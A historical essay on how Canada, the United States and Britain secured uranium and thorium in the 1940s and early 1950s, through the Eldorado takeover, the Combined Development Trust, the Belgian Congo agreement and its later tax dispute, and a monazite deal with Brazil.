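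Shareholders complained of high-handed treatment. TIME reports that officials bluntly told them not to ask questions, and they waited more than eighteen months for an answer. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the government said it had needed to take the company "to guarantee a Government supply".

Until January 1944 the Canadian government concealed that it was buying Eldorado. From then on, anyone who read the parliamentary debates could learn that the state had taken over a uranium and radium mine and what it had paid, but not what it wanted the uranium for. An attentive foreign government might have guessed the purpose. Ottawa accepted that risk, perhaps because taking over a mine was unremarkable in wartime. By 1944 Howe's department had been running many kinds of industries for years.

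The record supports the explanation given in August 1945, that the takeover was meant to secure the supply of uranium. Nobody in the discussions of 1942 spoke of keeping Canadian uranium from Germany, which had no means of reaching Great Bear Lake. Canada was not trying to supply a bomb of its own, either. In December 1945 Howe announced that the country would not pursue atomic weapons, a decision Bothwell attributes more to economics than to principle. Canada gained a place in the negotiations. In October 1945 King wrote in his diary how strange it was to find himself "at the very centre of the problem, through Canada possessing uranium".

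### The investigation of Eldorado's sales

A second motive for the takeover emerged in late 1945, when two small Toronto companies went to court to stop a government inquiry unknown to the public. TIME's *Suspicions* reported that the government had noticed something odd in Eldorado's business before and just after the expropriation. Financial interests had apparently tried to obtain the company's uranium and sell it for private profit, in breach of wartime metals regulations. The government also had reason to suspect an attempt to form an international uranium cartel that would include Eldorado and the Congo producers.

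In May 1945 it had put J. Grant Glassco, a Toronto accountant, in charge of the inquiry. He could search any building that might hold relevant records, "if necessary by force", and the orders listed 45 companies and individuals to whom this applied. They also gave him absolute discretion and protected him from legal liability for anything he did, or claimed to do, in the course of his duties.

The people under investigation included Pregel, the American sales agent, and Carl French, a company official. TIME did not name either man, and the government would not promise to publish Glassco's findings. The suspicion of a cartel was plausible, given the market-sharing agreement of 1939 and Pregel's attempt to buy the Staten Island ore. Such dealings were normal in the radium trade before the war, but once a bomb programme depended on the ore, they looked like a threat to Allied supply.

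These suspicions can't have been the main reason for the expropriation, though TIME cites them as a further one. King had agreed to buy the company in June 1942, on different grounds, and Glassco did not start work until sixteen months after the takeover. But ownership probably made Glassco's task easier, since the government now had the company's books. It also dealt with a weakness in the instruction of July 1943, which specified where Eldorado had to send its uranium. Under that instruction, private sales agents and their friends were still in the business, and ministers relied on the company to tell them the truth.

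### The workforce at Great Bear Lake

The state replaced a private company as the mine workers' employer in the middle of the war. Conditions above ground had already begun to improve. The company put up a recreation hall with a library, pool tables and films in 1943, and a bowling alley followed in 1944. Bothwell writes that conditions underground were in many respects worse than before, mainly because of the flooding.

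The concentrate left the mine in sacks. Photographs in the Toronto Metropolitan University exhibition show them piled on the dock at Port Radium, waiting for the lake boat. Men from the Dene, the Indigenous people of the region, carried sacks like these by hand at points along the route south. Years later their community, now called Déline, raised with the federal government, the mine's former owner, the question of whether this work had caused cancers among the carriers. A joint inquiry by the community and the government reported in 2005 that it could not establish whether radiation had caused any particular man's illness.

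### Atomic law after the war

Owning Eldorado gave the government one mine and one refinery, but others could still find uranium elsewhere in Canada. During the war the government therefore banned private prospectors from staking uranium claims, under PC 7167 and PC 7168, and reserved new finds for the Crown. It kept the ban until 30 December 1947, largely because the United Nations was still discussing what to do about uranium and atomic energy.

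Howe meanwhile asked Parliament for a permanent law. His bill, as TIME described it, proposed a board of five civilians with $3.5 million a year to spend on atomic research. The board would also supervise the mine at Great Bear Lake, the refinery at Port Hope and the new reactor site at Chalk River, Ontario. The bill became the Atomic Energy Control Act of 1946. The act let the Atomic Energy Control Board create companies of its own, and in 1952 the board used this power to set up Atomic Energy of Canada Limited to run the reactors.

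LaBine, the prospector who had built Eldorado, remained its president until 1947. His successor, William Bennett, was one of Howe's closest aides. Bennett had worked on the minister's first election campaign and then run his private office.

After the ban ended, anyone could look for uranium without special permission, although they needed a permit from the Board to drill, take samples away or sell ore. Eldorado tested up to six samples from any new discovery for free. The government also promised to buy uranium at guaranteed prices, at first until March 1953 and, after several extensions, until March 1962. Prospectors sold to Eldorado, which resold the oxide to the American Atomic Energy Commission without taking a profit. The state still controlled the trade through its company, but it no longer had to own the mines.

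This policy turned up far more uranium than the government had ever owned. For some years officials had doubted that the provinces, as opposed to the northern territories, had any uranium worth mining. In 1953, prospectors followed a Z-shaped rock formation shown on a 1922 government geological map, and in two months they staked about 1,600 claims in the Algoma district of Ontario. By the beginning of 1960, Canada had known reserves of about 370,000 tons of uranium oxide, 96 per cent of it in Algoma. The total was more than two hundred times the US Army's original target for the whole bomb project.

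The new ore was poor by the standards of 1942, with a little over 0.1 per cent oxide, compared with 0.58 per cent at Great Bear Lake and 65 per cent in the barrels on Staten Island. But there was an enormous amount of it, spread very evenly through the rock, and the government's prices made it profitable to mine. LaBine himself benefited from the new policy. After he left Eldorado, another of his companies, Gunnar, found a large uranium deposit in northern Saskatchewan.

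## The Combined Development Trust: how it was set up and what it sought

Canada could take over Eldorado because its mine and refinery were on Canadian soil. The United States and Britain had no such power over the Congo, which belonged to Belgium, or over uranium in neutral countries. They had to buy the ore or persuade its owners to sell to nobody else. On 13 June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed an Agreement and Declaration of Trust, which created the Combined Development Trust to buy ore jointly for the two governments. General Groves became its chairman.

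### The agreement of June 1944

The Trust's main task was to gain control of uranium and thorium supplies abroad and make sure they were developed. A State Department editorial note to David Lilienthal's early 1947 *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* summarizes its terms. The Trust's territory excluded the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Burma and the Dominions (the self-governing countries of the British Empire, including Canada and South Africa).

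In practice each government handled the uranium and thorium on its own soil. Eldorado's mine in Canada was therefore outside the Trust's territory, although C. D. Howe sat on the Combined Policy Committee, which directed the Trust. In late 1945 the Trust wanted control of some thorium stocks, most of them in the United States. Each government agreed to secure the stocks in its own territory, and the Manhattan Project handled the American ones.

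Thorium is a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American study of how to control atomic energy, pointed out that thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. But a country that already had a fair amount of uranium could add large quantities of thorium to make an explosive. Perfect control of uranium would have made control of thorium unnecessary, but the Trust wanted both in case some uranium escaped its control.

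The two governments were to bear equal obligations under the Trust's contracts. In late 1945, African Metals insisted on a gold clause, which ties the price to the value of gold, but American law did not allow the US negotiators to accept one. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the Trust's negotiators agreed to a gold clause on the British share of the price and a 15 per cent premium on the American share. The two governments might then pay different amounts for the same ore, but the committee decided that this still met the spirit of Articles 3(1) and 6 of the Trust agreement because both had taken on the same obligation.

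The Trust received uranium for the two governments' "joint account", according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*. The Combined Policy Committee decided who got it, and the allies later quarrelled over the division.

Groves had unusual influence because he ran the project that used the uranium and chaired the Trust that bought it. At the December 1945 meeting of the committee that supervised him, he was also a joint secretary, so he helped keep its records. The other secretary was Roger Makins, a British diplomat in Washington who was the Trust's deputy chairman until early 1947.

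### Why a trust

In law, a trust is an arrangement in which some people hold property for the benefit of others. This suited the two governments, which wanted to own uranium together without first settling how much belonged to each. It also gave them a single body that could sign contracts with private companies. Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, set out his country's September 1944 agreement with them in a letter, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944). The agreement describes the Trust as an agent of the two governments, which promised Belgium that the Trust would take delivery of the ore.

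The founders probably also chose this form for secrecy. A treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and senators would have asked why the country wanted so much uranium. Roosevelt could sign an executive agreement on his own authority. The Combined Policy Committee kept to this method after the war. In December 1945, it asked for an executive agreement in the form of a memorandum to replace the Quebec Agreement.

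A jointly owned company would have been possible but more awkward, because the founders would have had to incorporate it under one country's law and divide the shares. Legislatures also tend to scrutinize government-owned companies, and even Canada's wartime Crown corporations had to be audited.

The executive agreement had the drawback of resting on two men's signatures. By the end of July 1945 Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office, and their successors inherited a commitment that no legislature had approved.

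### Groves and the money

Between 1944 and 1947, Groves deposited $37.5 million for the Trust in a special account exempt from the usual auditing, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. The army paid roughly $2 a pound for finished oxide from the Congo, and at that price the money would have bought about 9,400 short tons. The Manhattan Project acquired only a little more than that from all its sources.

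The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that the Manhattan Project transferred tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, to keep the money secret and avoid oversight by Congress, and that he then passed the funds to the Trust and to a survey of the world's uranium.

The two versions agree on the approximate sum, on Groves's role and on the lack of normal checks, but they differ on whose account held the money. The museum's version is weaker on this point. It gives no source, and the same page dates the Belgian agreement to 1945, a year late. If Groves alone could sign for a special government account, someone retelling the story might easily have called the account his own. Neither version suggests that he spent any of the money on himself.

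The claim about Congress is easier to believe, because in early 1947 American officials were still discussing how to tell legislators about the Trust's purchases.

### The Murray Hill survey

The Trust needed to know where the world's uranium was before it could buy it up. Groves had started a secret survey to locate uranium and thorium, code-named the Murray Hill Area project. He was thinking about future atomic production as well as the needs of the war.

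The army worked through the Union Mines Development Corporation, which the Manhattan Project and the large chemical firm Union Carbide and Carbon Corporation created for the survey. Union Mines had its offices on the 18th floor of Union Carbide's New York building, alongside the army's Murray Hill engineers, according to the Nuclear Museum's guide to the project's sites in the city. Union Carbide already had a subsidiary that ran vanadium mills on the Colorado Plateau, so its interest in mineral deposits would have attracted less attention than a letter from the US Army asking about uranium.

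Much of the staff's work was reading tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, for any mention of uranium ore. Groves also sent geologists abroad. By the museum's count, the project compiled information on more than fifty countries.

A survey of this kind is good at finding deposits that somebody has already described, but much less useful for regions that nobody has explored or where the only people looking for uranium keep their results secret. Before the war, prospectors mostly wanted radium, so they had little reason to write about large bodies of low-grade ore. The survey could miss a lot even in an allied country. Groves's summary of the results did not mention Ontario, where prospectors found the huge Algoma field in 1953.

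### The estimate of December 1945

Groves reported the Trust's conclusions to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War and chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, on 3 December 1945. His letter, Groves (1945), *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust to the Chairman of the Combined Policy Committee*, compares the holdings of the "Trust group of nations" with those of all other countries. He did not define the group, but he included Brazil in it for thorium, so it included countries with which the Americans or the British had made agreements.

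| What Groves estimated | Share on the Trust's side | Where that share was | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Large lower-grade deposits open to early commercial development | 60% | South Africa | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% | United States and India | Soviet Union and Argentina |
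| Thorium supply | About 65% | India and Brazil | Not listed |

The 97 per cent is a share of what miners were producing at the time, not of the uranium in the ground. It partly reflects American demand, because the mines in the Congo and at Great Bear Lake had closed and then reopened to supply the bomb project. A new mine in any country would change the figure. Most of the 97 per cent depended on the Congo, where the Trust owned no mine and relied on a contract with a Belgian company.

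South Africa and Sweden had lower-grade ore than the Congo, but a mining company could hope to mine it profitably fairly soon. Groves credited the 60 per cent in this category to the "British Empire". He was right not to credit it to the Trust, because South Africa governed itself and Britain would have to negotiate for its uranium.

The Trust's side had only 35 per cent of the ore that was too poor for any company to mine at a normal price. The Soviet Union was one of the two countries that shared the other 65 per cent. Groves gave no tonnages for any category, and a small share of one could be far more uranium than a large share of another. The 97 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the Trust's overall position.

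The Trust's control of thorium was less secure than the figure implies. In December 1945 British officials were still negotiating with the Indian state of Travancore over its monazite, the sand that contains thorium, although they had already stopped the mining and gained control of exports. Brazil had agreed in July to let the Americans control its monazite. But Groves named Brazil and Argentina as countries that might challenge the Trust's group in ten years or more, though he thought the necessary industrial growth improbable.

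He saw only two possible challengers in the near future, the Soviet Union and, less probably, Sweden. He considered Soviet resources "far inferior" and doubted that anyone could exploit them without completely disregarding the cost. He thought new discoveries were fairly likely in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but did not expect those places to have the industry to use them. Groves relied a good deal on this kind of reasoning. In 1948 he wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviet Union did not have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientists to come close to matching the Manhattan Project.

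All these judgements rested on the assumption that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic energy project. Groves did not specify the kind of ton, or whether he was counting metal or oxide. Whichever he meant, it was a small amount, roughly 1 per cent of what the Manhattan Project acquired by the end of 1946. To keep a rival from building a bomb, the Trust would have had to keep the rival's stock below 100 tons indefinitely.

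The old Czech mine at Joachimsthal shows how hard that would be. At its pre-war rate, it could have produced 100 tons of oxide in five to seven years. Groves's letter does not mention Czechoslovakia.

He called the figures "rough approximations" that would keep changing, and wrote that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control over the world's uranium and thorium. He asked for the highest secrecy, and wanted to keep the findings from foreign governments and from Americans "who might be tempted to profit by the information". A speculator who knew which deposits the Trust wanted could have bought them first and raised the price.

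### Whether cost would stop a rival

Groves's confidence about the Soviet Union depended on cost, and the Combined Policy Committee heard much the same argument when it discussed his letter that month. Someone pointed out that exploiting the low-grade Soviet and Argentine deposits would require a revolution in extraction technique, and Groves added that there was no evidence of any high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. This was a fair report of his survey's findings, but the people conducting the survey had no good way of knowing what Soviet geologists might find.

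The post-war American study in the ICAAD archive took the opposite view. It argued that mining and extracting uranium accounted for so little of a bomb's cost that a government could also use poorer deposits, and that the richness of the ore was not critical within wide limits. The study also considered it hardly conceivable that the Soviet Union, with so much land in Europe and Asia, would fail to find more workable deposits.

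The prices of the time support the study. One plutonium bomb needed 24 metric tons of uranium, which came from roughly 62,000 pounds of oxide and cost about $125,000 at $2 a pound. In the 1950s, when most of Canada's known uranium was in poor ore, Eldorado paid Canadian mines $10.30 a pound. At that price, the same amount would have cost about $640,000, which was five times as much but still very little for a government prepared to build reactors and chemical plants.

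The study went too far by including granite, which it said contained between a fifth of an ounce and one ounce of uranium per ton. Even with perfect extraction, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required processing at least 750,000 tons of rock. Groves was right that some ore was too poor to be useful. But a great deal of ore was richer than granite and poorer than the ore in the barrels on Staten Island, and a frightened government might pay more for it than a company would consider reasonable.

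### The policy of exclusive control

At the same meeting in December 1945, Groves told the committee that the Trust's policy was to seek "exclusive control of all deposits and supplies of raw materials", wherever they might be. Because several members were new, he asked the committee to restate the policy. Patterson saw no alternative, at least until the governments reached some wider arrangement and had "adequate assurance from other powers". Secretary of State James Byrnes, Vannevar Bush and the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, agreed, and the committee approved the policy.

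Patterson's condition probably referred to international control. The American, British and Canadian leaders had already proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. At this meeting Lester Pearson, the Canadian ambassador, asked whether the committee would discuss how to set up the commission, and Byrnes said diplomats should keep handling this for the time being. The committee's members could see the Trust as a precaution in case the talks failed. A government outside the group might well have doubted that the three governments were sincere about the talks if it had known of the policy.

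The committee had also just heard Groves's letter, in which he ruled out complete control. The two positions are compatible if exclusive control was a goal to work toward without expecting to reach it fully. Each deposit the Trust secured might delay a rival or raise its costs, even if the Trust could not secure them all. But a policy like that has no obvious stopping point, and it needs some estimate of how much each purchase would delay a rival, which neither the letter nor the minutes contain.

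By this time the policy had little to do with supplying the wartime bomb. In late 1944 the army concluded that it had enough uranium from the Congo, Canada and Colorado for all its plants through the autumn of 1945, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO*. The Trust, only a few months old, was buying for the years after the war. Some of that uranium would supply later American and British programmes, but much of the buying was pre-emptive, intended mainly to deny uranium to anyone else.

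Groves also wanted to mine the rich ore as fast as possible, and told the committee that he hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. Moving the ore to American or British warehouses would put it beyond the reach of a new government in Brussels or the Congo. Groves warned at the same meeting of a worldwide trend towards nationalizing uranium, and Belgium had granted the two governments first refusal only for the length of the first contract and ten years after it.

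But if the policy of exhaustion had succeeded, it would also have used up the Trust's best asset. The Trust's near-monopoly was in current output, most of which came from one mine in the Congo. Once that mine was empty, a country looking for new uranium would have turned to poorer deposits, of which the Trust's side had a much smaller share by Groves's estimate. The stockpile would still have been useful, but it would not have stopped others from mining low-grade ore.

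### How Congress learned of the Trust

Donald Maclean, First Secretary at the British Embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent. According to the Nuclear Museum, his espionage gave Stalin some of the Trust's information. If so, the Soviet leadership may have known about the Trust's purchases before most American legislators did.

The arrangement came under pressure when civilians took over the American atomic programme. The new Atomic Energy Commission replaced Groves's organization at the end of 1946 and inherited the American side of the Trust. At first it kept buying uranium under the 1944 agreement, according to State Department records. But the law that created the commission required it to tell a joint committee of Congress about its activities, including those under the Trust, which officials code-named "Insecticide".

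Lilienthal, the commission's designated chairman, and his colleagues explained this to Makins in early 1947. They told him more than once that the State Department should report the wartime agreements to Congress, and that they had recommended this to the department several times. They also suggested treating those agreements as ended and making a new one on raw materials, which the government would report to Congress. Lilienthal recorded that this was only "conversation", because the two governments would have to settle the matter through their foreign ministries.

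In 1948 the Trust became the Combined Development Agency. The State Department printed the original agreement in 1967, in a volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States* for 1944.

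## The agreement with Belgium over Congo uranium

By early 1944 Edgar Sengier had sold the Americans nearly all the uranium that Union Minière had above ground. The rest lay in the flooded mine at Shinkolobwe, which he was in no hurry to drain. The Combined Development Trust could get this ore only if the company agreed to dig it and the Belgian government let it leave the Congo. Both consented under a secret agreement dated 26 September 1944, which the American, British and Belgian governments were still arguing about in 1951.

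### The bargaining in London

Sengier stopped signing new contracts and refused the Americans an option on future deliveries for commercial reasons. According to the Belgian weekly Humo (2022), which interviewed several historians, Union Minière did not want to take workers away from its copper mines, which were running at full capacity to fill existing contracts. Sengier also expected a good market for uranium after the war and hoped to renegotiate the price.

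The Americans and British then went to the Belgian government in exile in London, hoping that its ministers would make Sengier more cooperative. He had kept his 1942 sale secret even from them, as the Americans required. Jean-Louis Moreau, who co-wrote a history of Union Minière, told Humo that the Americans also tried to unsettle Sengier by saying they had heard that the company had supplied uranium to Nazi Germany. Rik Coolsaet, an emeritus professor at Ghent University, estimates that the company's staff in Brussels delivered about as much ore to the Germans between June 1940 and May 1943 as Sengier sold in New York.

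The Belgian ministers had legal authority over the Congo but little other leverage, since they depended on Allied armies to free their own country. Belgium had also promised the colony's resources to the war effort. In December 1943 Pierre Ryckmans, the Congo's governor-general, said the government had put all those resources at the Allies' disposal without reservation (quoted by the remembrance organisation Mémoire d'Auschwitz, 2020).

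The first draft of the agreement alarmed the Belgian ministers. Bert Govaerts, the biographer of the colonial minister Albert De Vleeschauwer, says it would have obliged Belgium to supply uranium indefinitely at a low price. The Americans insisted on speed and suggested that the bomb depended on the agreement. Govaerts calls this a bluff, because they already had more than enough uranium. The US Army's estimate of its stocks in late 1944 supports him.

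### What the agreement required

The memorandum that Spaak sent to the American ambassador sets out the terms of a sale in ten short paragraphs. African Metals, acting for Union Minière, would deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide to the Trust. The Belgian government guaranteed the delivery, and the United States and Britain guaranteed that the Trust would accept it. The American and British governments also promised to help the company obtain the materials it needed to reopen the mine. That promise mattered because a private firm could not freely order pumps and heavy machinery in wartime.

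The contract covered 1,720 short tons (about 1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide, slightly more than the army's original target for the whole bomb project. This amount was between 13 and 17 times the Trust's 100-ton minimum for an atomic energy project, depending on whether the minimum meant metal or oxide. It was enough to make the plutonium for about 55 bombs of the 1945 type.

All this uranium cost about $5 million at the basic price of $1.45 a pound for 1945, given in the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*.

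Belgium also agreed to offer the two governments all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo before offering it to anyone else. This right of first refusal lasted until ten years after the company completed the contract, so it could not expire before late 1954. Belgium could keep reasonable quantities for its own research and industry, but not for producing energy. The memorandum included no method for setting the price of any later ore.

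Two further promises concerned energy. If the United States and Britain decided to use ore obtained under the agreement as a commercial source of energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". If Belgium wanted to use the ore for energy, it had to consult the other two governments and obtain their agreement. The United States and Britain could decide for themselves when to begin commercial use. Their promise also covered only ore obtained under this agreement, so it might not have applied to a power station running on Canadian uranium.

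Sengier was satisfied, and wrote that the parties had accepted the plan he had proposed in a private conversation. Coolsaet considers the agreement little more than government approval of an existing commercial deal, and thinks Belgium did badly out of it. Luc Barbé, who has written a book on Belgium and the bomb, concedes that Belgium may have been paid less than the market price but points out that the Americans had won the war for Belgium.

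Coolsaet underrates how much the Belgian government's approval mattered to the Americans. A contract with Union Minière would have secured a quantity of ore, but only the Belgian state could promise to control exports for another decade, whoever owned the mine. The Trust needed that promise to keep Congo uranium from rivals.

### Gold and the later contracts

State Department records show that the Trust signed two more contracts with African Metals in 1945. They included a gold clause for Britain and a 15 per cent premium for the United States. The company presumably feared that the dollar or the pound would lose value before it was fully paid. The United States had devalued the dollar against gold in 1934, a year after Congress outlawed gold clauses.

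The premium came to about 22 cents a pound on a basic price of $1.45. The Americans paid it whatever happened to the dollar, while the gold clause cost Britain nothing unless sterling fell. Sterling fell by about 30 per cent against both gold and the dollar in September 1949, so any ore still due under the clause would then have cost Britain over 40 per cent more in sterling.

By the spring of 1951 the basic price had reached $3.40 a pound and was due to rise to $3.90 that summer. The buyers' rough figure for the Congo's output over the next four years was 10,000 short tons, which was more each year than the whole 1944 contract had promised. They had also spent or committed $13 million to develop the mine and build amenities around it.

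### How Belgium learned of the agreement

The last paragraph of the memorandum made it a military secret. According to Humo, the Belgian government backdated the agreement so that the next cabinet, which included Communists, would not learn of it. The introduction to a polemical Dutch-language history, posted by Boekenbank, gives 11 October 1944 as the real date of signing. Neither account includes a document that proves the backdating. The motive is plausible, since Communist ministers joined the government at the end of September.

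The shipments were hard to hide. By February 1947, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Uranium Deposits*, Brussels was full of rumours about a wartime deal, and Royalists had begun to compete with Communists in attacking the government over it. The report also claimed that Belgian laboratories had received no Congo uranium since the war. If so, Belgium was not using its right to keep ore for research.

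That May, Spaak, by then prime minister, told the Americans that the secrecy did more harm than good. In a memorandum that Kirk forwarded to Washington in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1947), Spaak argued that everybody already knew where the ore went and that the only important thing still in doubt was how long the agreement would last. He also asked how the two governments intended to honour the promise on commercial energy in paragraph 9(a), which he said was of "paramount importance for Belgium".

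The Americans could no longer easily keep that promise. Their Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, banned sharing information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that adequate international safeguards existed. In February 1947, Marshall privately told the ambassador that this law was the main American objection to cooperating with Belgian scientists (*The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium*, 1947).

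The British instead argued from the wording of the agreement that Belgium had a right to share in the use of atomic energy but not in the research, and that nobody had yet decided to use it commercially. Marshall let his ambassador endorse this reading. It fits the words of paragraph 9(a), but it left Belgium waiting for a decision that only the American and British governments could make. Donald Maclean, the British official who passed the argument to the State Department, was a Soviet agent, so the Soviet government may well have known the wording of the clause before the Belgian parliament did.

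In June 1947, Ambassador Kirk told the American Atomic Energy Commission that Spaak had called it unfortunate that Congress had passed an act in conflict with the "treaty". Gullion's notes of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1947), also record a concern that the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, did not want the ambassador to discuss with Spaak. The processes and installations for industrial atomic energy were in many respects the same as those for making bombs, so helping Belgium build a plant would raise the question of whether to allow such plants in Europe at all.

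On 3 July 1947 Spaak told parliament that Belgium had made the Congo's uranium available to the United States and Britain during the war and that the agreement was still in force, but he did not say how long it would last. His statement closely followed a text that the American and British ambassadors had drafted for him in January.

The agreement soon gave Belgium a ready reason to refuse the Soviet Union uranium. In trade talks in Moscow during the winter of 1947 to 1948, Soviet negotiators asked for uranium, and a Belgian delegate accepted a draft letter saying that Belgium would carefully consider supplying some in 1949. Spaak overruled the delegate. He told Moscow, in the terms of his statement to parliament, that Belgium could supply none in either year (Millard, 1948, *The Chargé in Belgium (Millard) to the Secretary of State*). Spaak thought the Soviets wanted a letter to use against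 the Americans more than they wanted the ore.

Marshall still would not let him publish the full text. In a March 1948 message, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium* (1948), Marshall warned that publication would prompt speculation about the ore shipments, which might help the Soviet Union estimate the rate of bomb production. Instead of industrial energy, he offered Belgium advice on radioactive isotopes for research and medicine.

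In August 1949 a new prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, told the Senate that Belgium had no secret treaty to deliver uranium to any foreign country. A month later his foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, went to the State Department to review the wording of the agreement. Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes van Zeeland and the Belgian ambassador discussing how to translate the agreement's title into French. They decided that it was an *accord*, not a treaty, and Eyskens's denial was accurate only in that sense.

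President Truman had just announced the Soviet atomic test, and van Zeeland wanted to reopen the provisions on first refusal and energy. The possibilities he mentioned included a research reactor in the Congo and a place for Belgian scientists in the American reactor programme.

### The tax dispute of 1950 and 1951

The three governments opened talks in Washington in January 1950. They accepted that commercial atomic power was still a long way off, so the Americans and British offered technical help in the meantime and said they would consider contributing money to a Belgian research programme. By early 1951 the Belgians wanted to raise the export tax on uranium and had also proposed that the buyers help pay for social programmes in the Congo and for its defence. Van Zeeland was under pressure at home, where a senator had questioned him about uranium on 8 March and drawn support from many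 benches.

In reply, the Americans and British argued that uranium had no world market and no significant commercial use, so the only fair price had to be based on the cost of production. They were already paying an export tax of 90 cents a pound, which would bring the Congo $18 million on 10,000 short tons. They had also spent billions of dollars on weapons that protected Belgium. They said aid to the Congo's people should come from general aid programmes and not be tied to uranium. They offered $8 million over four years for Belgian atomic research, equal to 40 cents a pound on top of the price.

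Belgium rejected pricing by cost in its answer of 1 June 1951, which the State Department printed as *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*. Belgium argued that the method might suit a material with practically unlimited deposits, but that the Congo's ore was rich and scarce, and the mine could well be empty by the end of the current contracts. An ordinary industrial profit, it said, would not compensate the owner for losing the mine.

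The Belgians also blamed wartime secrecy for the low tax. In 1944 the Congo charged special surtaxes on exports such as tin, cadmium and gold. The governments postponed the surtax on uranium only to hide the metal's importance, so the wartime price did not allow for one. When the colony introduced the tax in 1947, Union Minière paid it out of its profits. Citing the company's calculations, the Belgians said that the buyers paid $2 to $2.50 more per pound of oxide for Colorado ore than for Congo ore, so Congo ore would still be cheaper after a further tax of 200 francs a kilo, about $1.80 a pound.

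The Belgians' best argument was the comparison with Colorado. Poor ore costs more to process, so under cost-based pricing the owner of a rich deposit receives less for the same oxide. The buyers therefore kept most of the benefit of Shinkolobwe's rich ore. They were right that uranium had no open market, but they had helped prevent one by taking the Congo's whole output and holding first refusal on any further supply.

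Other Belgian arguments were weaker at the meeting of 11 June 1951, which the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) records. The Belgians had listed the taxes on eight other Congo exports to show that they wanted only equal treatment for uranium. George Perkins, an American official, pointed out that uranium already paid more than any of them. He was right. At about 100 francs a kilo, the uranium tax came to 100,000 francs a ton, while the tax on cadmium, the highest on the list, was 96,450. Ryckmans, now Belgium's chief atomic negotiator, replied that the tax should reflect uranium's intrinsic value.

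Perkins also remarked that mineral prices usually allow for mines running out. Ryckmans answered that uranium was unique, and that the colonial government would have to account to the Congo's people for its "stewardship" of it. Yet Belgium planned to spend part of the new revenue on atomic research at home, which Ryckmans said would make the Congo's uranium more valuable. The British representative, Sir Christopher Steel, observed that by this reasoning American and British research benefited the Congo too.

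Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was mainly worried about Congress. He did not want any wording that implied American consent to the tax, because he thought legislators would approve the money more readily if Belgium had simply imposed the tax.

On 12 July the Atomic Energy Commission approved a draft settlement that it expected the Belgians to accept, according to its minutes, *Meeting No. 578* (1951). The settlement provided for technical assistance to Belgium and a public announcement that the Congo would earn more from its uranium. Ryckmans had wanted it presented this way. The minutes give no figure for the increase.

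### The miners and the later history of Shinkolobwe

The agreement's ten paragraphs do not mention the Congolese who dug the ore. Nobody asked for their consent, and in the 1951 talks a former colonial governor spoke on their behalf. Before the war, Union Minière kept its uranium miners in fenced camps on very low pay. Military Wiki's *Belgian Congo in World War II* reports that the company's workforce rose from 25,000 in 1938 to 49,000 in 1944. The wiki is unsigned, and its figures cover all the company's mines, so they do not show how many men worked with uranium. Part of the $13 million the buyers provided was for amenities in the mine area, but it is unclear how much of this reached Congolese workers.

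The Belgians' warning that the mine would soon be empty is hard to check. Emmanuel Gerard, a historian at Leuven, told Humo that nothing was left to extract by the time of the Congo's independence in 1960. According to the book introduction on Boekenbank, geologists in 1959 still expected at least 12,500 tons of oxide. The book was written to attack the accepted history, so its figure needs independent support, but the mine's closure does not prove that it was empty. By then the Americans had other sources and did not renew their exclusive contract.

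According to the same introduction, thousands of informal miners moved into Shinkolobwe after soldiers stopped guarding it in 1997. They were mainly looking for heterogenite, a cobalt ore. In 2004 an old gallery collapsed and killed at least nine of them, and President Joseph Kabila banned all mining there.

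## The attempts in Sweden, Brazil, India, Portugal and South Africa

The Congo supplied most of the Trust's uranium, but the policy of exclusive control covered every deposit abroad, so American and British officials also approached half a dozen other governments. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering rare ores* (1986) is the main study of these dealings. A bookseller's summary of it calls the effort one of the most startling examples of "dollar diplomacy". That label fits the Congo better than most of the other cases, where the sums on offer were often tiny and several owners wanted something other than money, such as a processing plant, political independence or credible neutrality.

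### Brazil's thorium

On 17 February 1945 Edward Stettinius, the US Secretary of State, met President Getúlio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, with Vargas's daughter interpreting. When they came to thorium, Stettinius called in Major John Vance of Groves's staff. *Memorandum by the Commanding General, Manhattan Engineer District (Groves)* (Groves, 1945) records Vance's account of the meeting. Stettinius wanted Brazil to promise to sell monazite to the United States on reasonable terms, and to nobody else without American consent. Price and quantity could be settled later.

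He told Vargas that the United States needed monazite for industry. It had bought Brazil's entire export for five years, he said, but India had cheaper labour and richer sand and might soon dominate the market. American manufacturers did use the rare earth metals in monazite, but he did not mention that the mineral also mattered for the bomb. Vargas agreed to negotiate, on condition that his government approved the result.

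The two countries signed the agreement on 10 July 1945. It covered 3,000 tons of monazite for a little over £23,000, or roughly $31 a ton at the exchange rate of the time. The total was less than the cost of the uranium for one plutonium bomb. The agreement ran for three years, and the Americans could extend it.

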